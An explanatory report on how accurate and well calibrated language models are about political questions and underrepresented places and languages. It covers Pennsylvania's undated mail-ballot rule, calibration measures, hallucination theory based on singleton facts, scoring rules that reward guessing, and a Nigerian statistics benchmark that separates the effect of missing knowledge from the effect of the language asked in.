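# How reliable language models are on political topics and in underrepresented contexts

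## What it means for an answer about politics to be reliable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, having learned from an enormous number of documents which words tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, as do the summaries that search engines now place above their results. People use them to find out how to register to vote, who is standing for office, what a government has spent, or whether a politician's claim is true. The reliability of an answer depends on whether it is correct, whether it contains enough information to act on, and whether its confidence reflects its chance of being right. Answers tend to be worse on subjects people have written little about, such as the rules of a single county, and in languages with little text online.

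*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026, which found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them every day. Pew's figure for 2024 was 33%, but that question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots, so the size of the rise is approximate. In the 2026 survey, 42% of adults search for information with a chatbot and 13% get news from one. More people, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them. Pew did not count questions about elections separately, and people might well consider looking up a registration deadline to be searching for information rather than getting news.

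### One ballot and four bad answers

A Pennsylvania voter seals her mail ballot, then notices she left the date line on the envelope blank. She asks a chatbot whether the ballot will count.

As of early December 2026, the answer is yes, with conditions. A 2019 Pennsylvania law requires mail voters to sign and date the return envelope, although officials don't use the date to determine whether a ballot arrived on time, according to Votebeat (2025), a newsroom that covers election administration. Some counties rejected thousands of ballots over the date. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the requirement violates the US Constitution, and by that October officials were working under state guidance that the date does not affect whether an envelope is valid, according to NewtownPANow (2025). Voters must still put the ballot inside a secrecy envelope, sign the outer envelope, and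 get it to the county by 8 p.m. on Election Day, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's election page.

The county must receive the ballot by 8 p.m. on Election Day, so the chatbot would be wrong to reply that an Election Day postmark is enough. A voter who relied on that answer could lose her vote.

If the model replies that the county will reject the ballot, its answer is out of date. Courts have reversed the rule several times since 2020, so counties had to discard undated ballots in some elections and not in others (Walker, 2026). Much of the writing about the rule therefore describes a version that no longer holds. The mistake is common. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots a related question, and all six gave the old rule in English, Spanish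 or both.

A bare "yes" is true, but it omits the signature, the secrecy envelope, the deadline and what happens if something else is wrong with the envelope. PhillyVoice's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court* (2025) describes a September 2025 ruling that requires counties to notify voters whose ballots they are going to reject. Each county still decides whether to let the voter fix the mistake. A good answer should surely mention the signature, but how much of the rest it should include is open to argument.

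Finally, the chatbot might overconfidently assure her that Pennsylvania has settled the matter and she need never worry about the date again. Rivas (2026), in *Trump DOJ asks Supreme Court to make voting restrictions harder to challenge*, reports that the Republican National Committee and the state have asked the US Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, an outlet whose founder's law firm represents the plaintiffs. On 2 December the federal government's lawyers, Sauer, Trainor and colleagues, called the ruling incorrect in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* and urged the justices to take the case. Higher courts had restored the requirement each previous time it was struck down, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania must stop throwing out mail ballots over date errors, court rules*. If she relies on the chatbot's assurance in 2028, the rule may have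 changed again.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is finished. Many recent models write intermediate reasoning before the answer, and they produce it the same way.

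The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token across a huge collection of documents, and the parameters are adjusted after each miss. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its parameters alone, without looking anything up. This knowledge is not kept in a table with a row for each state and a date of last revision, and it includes nothing written after training ended.

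A language model's prose is equally smooth whether or not the model has the fact. After the words "The capital of Pennsylvania is", the model assigns nearly all the probability to Harrisburg. In a sentence giving the last day on which a particular county accepts corrections to a ballot envelope, the wording around the date is easy to predict because the training text contains thousands of similar sentences, but the probability for the date itself may be spread over a dozen candidates. The software picks one anyway, and the reader sees no sign of the others. Developers can train a model to write "I am not certain" in such places, but that phrase is also a learned pattern, and it can be missing where it is needed or appear where it is not. Statistical theory gives a reason to expect errors on facts that the training text states only once.

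In retrieval, a system uses the question to search for documents, for example on the web, and adds passages from them to the text that the model is continuing. The model can then copy a deadline that was not in its training data. This helps only if the system runs a search and finds a current page that answers the question, and the model reads the page correctly. An official page can be accurate but incomplete. Pennsylvania's page has an instruction for voters to write the date but no information about what happens to a ballot without one, so a model with only that page could easily conclude that the ballot is void.

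De la Fuente and colleagues made web search available in all their tests, and they take a missing citation as a likely sign that the model did not search. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, well below the rate for the whole set. Among the Spanish answers without citations, fewer than one in ten were complete. The comparison suggests that retrieval matters a good deal, but the team did not randomize which questions the models searched for, and the questions on which a model skipped the search may have differed from the rest.

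### Accuracy, omission and confidence

Accuracy is the share of answers, or of separate claims within answers, that match a stated reference such as an official source. A true answer can still omit something the reader needs, such as a deadline, an exception or a candidate. Published figures do not always separate accuracy from omission. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no false claims in its main round of tests, although ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The top grade in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, by contrast, required an answer to be complete as well as correct, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Graders can also classify the same error differently. De la Fuente's graders marked an answer as inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic, which another grader might have called an omission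 or excessive confidence.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by taking the probability it assigns to its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or putting the question several times and counting how often the answers agree. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are correct. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, just as one dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 70% chance of rain.

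The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence, cuts them into groups, and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the sum runs over all groups. Zero is a perfect score.

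A perfect score can hide a lot. For example, a model might give ten answers on national politics and ten on local politics, and report 70% confidence in each.

| Answers | Number | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National politics | 10 | 70% | 9 | 90% | Confidence 20 points too low |
| Local politics | 10 | 70% | 5 | 50% | Confidence 20 points too high |
| All | 20 | 70% | 14 | 70% | None |

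All twenty answers have the same confidence, so the formula groups them together and gives an error of |0.70 − 0.70| = 0. When computed separately, the error is 0.20 for each subject. A developer could publish the pooled figure in good faith, but a person asking about the county would still get answers that are right half the time and reported with 70% confidence.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In the example, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) makes the same point with a model that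 is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

If the model's stated confidence were instead 90% on the ten national questions and 50% on the ten local ones, with the same answers right and wrong, the ECE would still be zero overall. It would also be zero within each subject, and the AUROC would rise to 0.74.

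The difference matters for abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person or another source. If the second system abstains whenever its confidence is under 60%, it answers ten questions and gets nine right, so the error rate on the questions it answers drops from 30% to 10%. The first system is 70% confident in every answer, so any threshold lets through all twenty answers or none. Lowering its confidence across the board wouldn't help because, as Grimbly notes, any rescaling that keeps the order of the answers leaves the AUROC unchanged. But even good abstention leaves some questions unanswered, and in this example they are all local ones, so only the people who ask local questions go without an answer from the system.

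### Which political answers anyone can grade

"Politics" covers material of very different kinds, and the undated ballot touches most of them.

The easiest facts are well-known ones, such as the capital of a state, the name of a president, or whether Pennsylvania has mail voting. Many documents repeat them and nobody disputes the correct answer, so grading is simple. The main risk is that someone new has taken office since the model's training ended.

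Official statistics can be graded once the question specifies what to count, where and when. Pennsylvania updates its voter registration figures every week, so a number can be right one day and wrong a few days later. Definitions matter even in a simple count. Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court signals it will hear high-stakes case on Pennsylvania mail ballots* cites an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania, which found that voters in the state initially cast about 18,000 ballots with errors in 2024 and that about half of these were later corrected and counted. These figures come from an advocacy group, not the state. By this analysis, the number of ballots that "had problems" is about twice the number that were never counted.

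Answers about local and changing procedures can also be graded, but the reference answers take work to write and soon become outdated. De la Fuente's team wrote full answers from official websites, then checked recent lawsuits and legislation because the official pages alone would not always have been enough. Some rules are also temporary. Arizona used to give voters five business days after a federal election to resolve a mismatched signature, but a law changed this to five calendar days for the 2024 to 2026 election cycles. An answer giving the older deadline was wrong in 2026 but could become correct again once that law expires.

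A grader can usually check only part of an answer about a disputed claim. One such claim is that the handwritten date helps to catch fraud. The appeals court found its capacity to do so "extremely limited and unlikely". According to Rivas, the federal government replies that states should not have to produce extensive evidence that such a rule works. A grader can check whether a chatbot reports the ruling correctly, but judging the claim itself true or false requires interpreting the evidence, and two careful graders may disagree.

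Some political questions have no agreed answer, such as whether a state should discard a ballot over a missing date. Accuracy and calibration don't apply to these questions, because both require answers that can be marked right or wrong. A researcher can still check whether the facts in a reply are correct and whether it leaves out a major position.

A single score for "political accuracy" depends heavily on which questions are in the test. A model will score high on a test about capitals and presidents, but that score has little bearing on how reliably it would answer the voter with the envelope.

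### Underrepresented contexts

An underrepresented context is a place, language, office or group about which the training text holds little, or little in usable form. Many examples involve poor countries or small languages. Grimbly notes that Africa has more than two thousand languages, about a third of the world's total, and that most of them lack resources for language technology. But such contexts also exist within rich, heavily documented countries. Judges, reporters and campaigners have written at length about Pennsylvania's date requirement, for example. Each county, however, decides whether a voter may repair a faulty envelope, and by what day, and the state's own page advises reporters to contact the county office to find out. The written record of a county's policy may be a single web page or a PDF left over from the last election.

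Elections are probably the best-covered part of local government. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to less visible civic processes, which get less attention from officials and journalists. The extreme case is a data void, a subject with so few authoritative pages that whatever anyone publishes about it dominates, including material planted on purpose.

A thin record can mean that few documents state a fact or that little text exists in a language, and one can occur without the other. Thousands of English and French documents name Senegal's president, but someone who asks for the name in Wolof is using a language with little text. An English speaker who asks about a correction deadline in rural Pennsylvania is using the language models handle best, but perhaps only one page gives the deadline.

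## Why rare facts are answered wrongly: the statistical theory

A chatbot can repeat falsehoods from its training text, but Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that it would produce falsehoods even if every document in that text were true. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a county clerk's name from the county's size or region. Addition does follow a pattern, so a model can learn it and apply it to numbers that never appeared in its training text. For arbitrary facts, the theorem sets a minimum rate of plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. This minimum is roughly the share of singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

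### The bound and where it comes from

In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

F ≥ S − M − 300 × (T / P) − 7/√n

- F is the share of the model's statements that are false.
- S is the singleton share, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n.
- M is the model's miscalibration, in a special sense explained below.
- T is the number of true statements of this kind and P the number of plausible false ones. If a million names could fill an office and only one is right, this term comes to 0.0003.
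- n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that each states at most one arbitrary fact. The last term allows for luck in which documents ended up in the training text, and with a million documents it is 0.007.

The singleton share estimates how much is missing from the training text. Alan Turing had the idea, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she saw only once. If a sighting chosen at random had come last, it would have been new to her only if its species appears nowhere else in the log. The chance of that is 50 in 1,000, so about 5% of her next sightings should be of species she has not yet logged.

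The same reasoning applies to text. If 30% of the statements about local officials in a large collection appear only once, then about 30% of any further statements from the same sources would be new. A model that fits its training text well reproduces this proportion, so it gives about 30% of its probability to statements that are not in that text. Some of these are true, but no pattern distinguishes them from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of the 30% goes to falsehoods.

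Most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions favor the model. They assume that the training text contains no errors, that the world never changes, and that the model generates text without a question that might mislead it. Real conditions are worse, so the real error rate should be higher. But they also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is too pessimistic for many political facts.

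### Two meanings of calibration

In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala use calibration to compare how often a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in the kind of text it learned from. In the ordinary sense, calibration compares a model's confidence in its answers with the share that are right. The title can easily suggest, wrongly, that a model calibrated in this ordinary sense has to make things up.

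Suppose ten people might be the clerk of some county, and nothing in the training text favors any of them. A model that gives each name a probability of 10% is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. The software then picks one name and states it without qualification, as in "The county clerk is Maria Lopez," which is wrong nine times out of ten. If the model added that it had a one in ten chance of being right, its stated confidence would be calibrated too. Claiming to be certain would make it badly overconfident, even though its probabilities for the ten names would be the same. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense because ordinary documents seldom say that.

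The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse because both are compared to a weather forecaster's and measured by sorting probabilities into groups. Kalai and Vempala also reprint an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam, although they warn that it measures something different. When the only possible outputs are A, B, C and D, the probability of an output is also the model's confidence in that answer, but the two are no longer the same when the model writes sentences.

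### Three hundred facts in a thousand

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about local office-holders, and 300 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton share is then 0.30. If the model is perfectly calibrated to its text and the correction terms are negligible, at least 30% of what it generates about local office-holders will be false. With a miscalibration of 0.10, that minimum falls to 20%.

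The floor on the error rate depends on singletons as a share of all statements, not of distinct facts. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct facts, of which 300 appear once and the other 700 appear four times each. That makes 3,100 statements, so the singleton share is 300/3,100, or just under 10%. If the 1,000 were statements instead, the same 300 singletons would give a floor of 30%.

The correction terms also matter at this size. For 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, which cuts the floor from 30% to 8%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a later version of the theorem that includes questions and abstention. Its correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. At N = 1,000 that is about 2.4, so the theorem gives no floor. If the same 30% held across a hundred million statements,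 the correction would be about 0.015 and the floor would be just over 28%. The 30% figure therefore makes sense only for a very large collection.

The unavoidable errors concern office-holders whom the training text never names, and the theorem uses the 300 singletons to estimate how many of them there are. It does not imply that a model will get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model could memorize every one.

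In practice, models get singletons wrong too, for a different reason. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that appear rarely in training text. During training, a fact in thousands of documents repeatedly shifts the model's parameters in the same direction, whereas a fact in one document causes a small shift that later updates can undo. A model can also reduce its average error by favoring a common continuation, such as a frequent surname, over the particular name in a single document. The survey's examples of weak spots include local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

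### Generating the truth and recognizing it

The argument extends beyond arbitrary facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the later paper, proves that generating true statements is at least as hard as distinguishing them from false ones.

The proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Half of the test statements are true ones from natural text, and half are falsehoods picked at random.

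The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It may accept a falsehood. The model then gives that falsehood a probability above the cut-off, and will generate it at least twice as often as it turns up in the test. Or the judge may reject a true statement. A model that fits its text gives low-rated statements about as much probability in total as they have in natural text. But each of them gets very little, and there are too few true ones to use up the total, so falsehoods receive most of the rest. Since true statements make up only half the test, this kind of mistake also counts double:

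false statements ≥ 2 × judge's mistakes − (T / P) − δ

Here δ is the miscalibration at the cut-off. If the judge is wrong on 15% of the mixture, the model must produce falsehoods at least about 30% of the time.

Singletons are only one reason a judge might fail. Models have often invented references to articles, but the singleton share gives no reason to expect that error, since most publications appear in many places, including their authors' own web pages. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database does, so models may get even well-documented facts wrong.

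### Why guessing pays

The statistical theory concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the falsehoods that remain to the way developers test their models. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

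On a test like that, a model with a 10% chance of naming the right clerk scores 0.1 points on average if it names someone and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore raises its expected score even when the guess is probably wrong. Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

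The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering. That is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, the tester solves t = L/(1 + L) and gets

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. At exactly 75% it makes no difference. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

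Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they published with and without a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The remaining responses were abstentions.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
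|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check lowered the share of wrong answers by about 30 points and the share of right answers by 7. Most people who need a registration deadline would accept fewer right answers to avoid that many wrong ones. But on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, all four models would score lower with the check. If the leaderboard also subtracted one point for each wrong answer, all four would score higher with it.

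The team also wants test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust. When the instructions set the penalty at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that common scoring rules discourage a useful precaution, but it does not measure how much those rules shaped the training of any particular model.

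### Ways around the floor

The simplest way for a model to avoid stating falsehoods is to decline to answer when it is uncertain. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its researchers' work, says that hallucinations are not inevitable for this reason. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, and "I don't know" for everything else, would never state a falsehood, but it would be of little use to someone with a question about her own county. OpenAI adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer anyone could find.

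Retrieval is another way to avoid the bound, which applies to what a pretrained model generates from stored knowledge. But when the search finds nothing useful, training a model to maximize accuracy still encourages it to guess.

Giving up calibration helps less than the theorem might suggest. Under the same main assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model that produces statements outside its training text will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. One of Kalai and Vempala's weaker bounds shrinks as the training text grows, which had left some hope that enough text would solve the problem, but Das and Srivastava's bound does not. More training text may leave fewer facts unseen, but it cannot by itself eliminate falsehoods while the model keeps producing statements that text does not contain.

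Using patterns is a better way to avoid these errors. A model can work out the date of a US presidential election that nobody has written about, because federal law fixes the day. Many political facts are less predictable than that date but more predictable than the clerk's name. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If a model picks statements that each have a probability p of being true, it will pick, on average, p/(1 − p) true ones for every false one. Suppose four out of five sheriffs are still in office two years after the training text last mentions them. A model that names the last known sheriff will then be right four times for each time it is wrong.

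Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their version in materials science and genomics by training models on data with different singleton shares. More singletons led to more correct discoveries. With a high singleton share, a model will produce more statements that were not in its training data, but this doesn't have to mean more error. Whether those statements are true depends on how much of the subject follows a pattern.

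### Testing the theory

Singletons in a commercial model's training text are hard to count, so researchers test the theory on small models or by indirect means. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained models that choose each item in a list based only on the one before it, using facts about films. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton share, because miscalibration rose too.

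They then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced false output by roughly 40%. This also fits the theory, because they used the repetition to make the model miscalibrated. But in the two models from the GPT-2 family, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased false output, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. The direction of the main result is convincing, but the size of the reduction may not carry over to large models.

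*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 new ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. The result includes 3,567 invented elections, such as a "Polish Amarante municipal election". Because these elections are invented, anything a model says about one is false, unless it says that it can't identify the election.

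Models were more likely to treat an invented item as real when the question assumed it existed. Six small open models did so in 16.2% of answers when asked whether the item existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, showed the same pattern with invented events, works and places. It treated them as real 9% of the time when asked whether they existed, 14% when asked for a date, and 28% when asked for a location. For a voter, asking where a runoff is taking place when there is none is therefore riskier than asking whether there is one.

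The theory implies that a model should have trouble distinguishing a real but obscure election from an invented one. Jung and Gonen tested this by comparing how often models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common items, across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rate for invented items correlated strongly with the rate for rare items (0.78) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.31). This supports the theory, but it does not measure how often models are right about rare items. Some of the most cautious models also declined more questions about common items. The main tests ran without web search, which Jung and Gonen say often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names.

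Even when a model declined to answer, it sometimes gave false information about something related. Jung and Gonen found this in 11 of the 64 such replies they read.

### What to expect for politics

Facts about local government closely fit the theory. Kalai and Vempala give public meeting notes as an example of text whose facts may appear nowhere else. A drainage commissioner may be named in only one set of minutes, while the president is named in millions of documents. Developers make this worse when they remove duplicates from training text, because an election notice that twenty websites reprinted may then count only once. Collecting more text also adds more small places with one page each. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections of this kind, the share of things that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

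The theory therefore predicts more errors about minor offices and small places. It does not predict how many more, so matched tests across countries are needed to measure the difference.

Models should also make errors on new rules, and the theorem's lower bound probably underestimates how many. A rule that took effect last month appears in few documents or none, while hundreds may still describe the rule it replaced. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes an unchanging world and training text without errors. The six chatbots gave Pennsylvania's old rule on undated ballots, probably because it had been the common answer for years.

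These errors should not make the prose worse. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so the theory gives no reason to expect mistakes in them.

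## Tests that separate missing facts from weak languages

When a model gives a wrong answer to a Yoruba question about Nigeria, it may lack the fact or handle Yoruba badly. The knowledge effect is the accuracy a model loses because it lacks the fact in every language. The language effect is the accuracy it loses because of the language of the question. Chatbots' weaker Spanish answers about US voting are at least partly a language effect, since the voting rules are the same in English and Spanish. Better handling of Yoruba would help only a model that has the fact.

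Earlier tests usually varied either the country or the language. *WorldBench* (2024) asked models the same World Bank questions about different countries. Error rates were notably higher for poorer countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a summary in *BRoverbs* (2025). Other researchers translated general questions into African languages, which tests a model's command of the language but not its knowledge of Africa. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) varied both the country and the language.

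### One hundred questions in fifteen versions

Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin (an English-based creole), then translated them into English. Most of the answers are figures from Nigeria's population and health statistics, such as the total fertility rate (the number of children an average woman would have at current birth rates). The writers took the answers from official sources.

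The team then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, using those countries' official statistics. Where a question made no sense for another country, they used the nearest equivalent. Across five languages and three countries, they asked each model 1,500 questions.

The test covered eight models. Six were large general models from American, French and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, were much smaller models adapted to African languages. All eight answered from stored knowledge, in the language of the question, and Claude Opus 5 graded the answers. The table gives the average share of right answers across the eight models.

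| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Each row covers one language, so differences between countries within a row measure the knowledge effect, which is about 30 points in English. Each column covers the same facts in different languages, so differences within a column measure the language effect. The difference between English and Yoruba is 9 points for Nigeria and 22 to 24 points for the UK and US.

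One of the Nigerian questions shows the language effect clearly. It asks for the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 national survey, which was 15 to 49. All eight models answered correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba.

### How the two effects combine

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the 30-point knowledge effect dominates because it is more than three times the largest language effect on Nigerian questions. This comparison understates the effect of language, because the models answered only 20% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and so had few points to lose in Yoruba. A fairer comparison measures both effects from the models' 49% score on UK questions in English. Switching to Nigerian questions lowers that score by 29 points and switching to Yoruba lowers it by 22, so the knowledge effect is still larger, but not three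 times as large.

The two effects also roughly multiply. In every language, the models' accuracy on Nigeria is about 40% of their accuracy on the UK and US. For every country, their accuracy in Yoruba is a little over half their accuracy in English. They score about 50% on UK and US questions in English, so their expected score on Nigerian questions in Yoruba is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.56, or about 11%, which matches their actual score.

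The models behind these averages differed widely. On UK and US questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did nearly as well in the four Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two-thirds of their accuracy. The best models therefore show a small language effect but still a large knowledge effect. The three strongest scored 66% to 79% on UK and US questions in English, and 28% or 29% on questions about Nigeria. No model scored above 31% on Nigeria in any language.

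Adapting a small model to Nigerian languages didn't close either gap. Its developers trained N-ATLaS on about 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. On Nigerian questions, it scored 15% in English, 12% in Hausa and 6% in Igbo, despite equal amounts of training in Hausa and Igbo. Both adapted models are far smaller than the others, so this does not show what the same training would do for a large model.

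Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models knew the answers but had trouble writing them in a Nigerian language. They kept the Nigerian questions in the original four languages and asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and changed by less than one point for each of the others. The researchers take this to mean that a model that fails in Yoruba does not know the fact. But the questions were still in Yoruba, so a model that misread the question would fail either way, and most of the answers were numbers, which require very little Yoruba to write. The experiment rules out trouble writing the answer as an important cause, but not trouble understanding the question, and the 9-point gain from asking in English suggests that understanding the question matters.

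### Weak points in the Nigerian test

Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from the final report of the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. A model that learned little from that report would get most of the questions wrong, so the test covers fewer independent facts than its size suggests.

The report came out in 2025, so some models may have had little chance to learn from it. Many of the UK and US figures come from censuses held in 2020 and 2021, so other writers had longer to repeat them. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on the 2006 Nigerian census, with 9.2% of answers right. But that figure, 11 of 120 answers, comes from only three questions, each put to eight models in five languages. Three questions are too few to show that the age of a statistic makes no difference.

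The questions also vary widely in difficulty. Eleven ask about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and the models got 59.8% of these right, compared with only 8.6% of the 81 questions from the 2024 survey. Those eleven questions account for over two-fifths of all the right answers about Nigeria, so the models' accuracy on the actual statistics was lower than the headline figure of 20%.

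The UK and US questions may be easier because an AI research assistant found the answers by searching the web, and the Nigerian speakers then checked them. Figures that are easy to find this way probably appear on many pages. Five of the UK answers come from legislation, which suggests that some of the substitute questions test a different kind of fact. These differences could account for part of the 30-point gap, but probably not most of it.

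Claude Opus 5 graded all the models' answers, including its own, and no human or second model checked its grades. A bias toward its own answers could raise its rank, although it still placed behind GPT-5.6 on Nigerian questions. Such a bias would not explain why all the models did worse on Nigeria. Weakness in reading Yoruba would be a more serious problem, because the grader could reject correct Yoruba answers and make the language effect look too large.

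### Whether online prominence explains the gap

Afolabi and colleagues argue that the knowledge effect does not arise because people write much less about Nigeria online. The US is far more prominent online than the UK, yet the models' scores on the two countries were within about one point of each other in every language. If prominence caused the Nigerian gap, they reason, it should also have produced a gap between the US and the UK.

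This does not follow if extra repetition stops helping after a certain point. A model may learn a statistic equally well from a thousand pages and from ten thousand, but fail to learn one that appears on two pages. The UK and US could both be past that point, and Nigeria well short of it. The statistical theory of singletons also concerns rare facts.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of prominence. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a database of 100 million statements that GPT-4.1 produced when repeatedly asked what it knew. Of the nationalities given in those statements, 31.5% were American and 12.4% were British. Nigerian was not among the ten most common, so its share was below the tenth's 1.4%. By this rough measure, the US is about two and a half times as prominent as the UK, while the UK is at least about nine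 times as prominent as Nigeria. So even if prominence makes no difference between the US and the UK, it could make a large one between the UK and Nigeria.

Other evidence also suggests that frequency matters. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that models' recall of facts improves with topic frequency and model size. In *NaijaFacts*, accuracy is highest in English, followed by Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and Afolabi and colleagues link this order to the amount of web text in each language. A better test of prominence would count how often each statistic appears in the training text, rather than how often people mention the country.

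### Capitals, leaders and official statistics

To see whether Nigeria was unusual, the team built English question sets for all 54 African countries, with 118 to 125 questions on each. They tested only Claude Opus 5, which again graded its own answers. It got 97.7% of the politics questions and 95.8% of the culture questions right, but only 26.0% of the statistics questions.

The model's overall score depends on the mix of questions, even though its knowledge stays the same. The politics and culture questions concern well-known facts, such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. The model would score about 97% on these questions alone and seem extremely well informed about Africa. It scores 40.1% on the team's full set, because four-fifths of those questions are about statistics. If each subject counted equally, it would score 73%.

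Overall scores can hide regional differences in the same way. *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, found that models did worst on African and Asian content. But 78% of its questions concern North America, so those weak results hardly affect the overall score.

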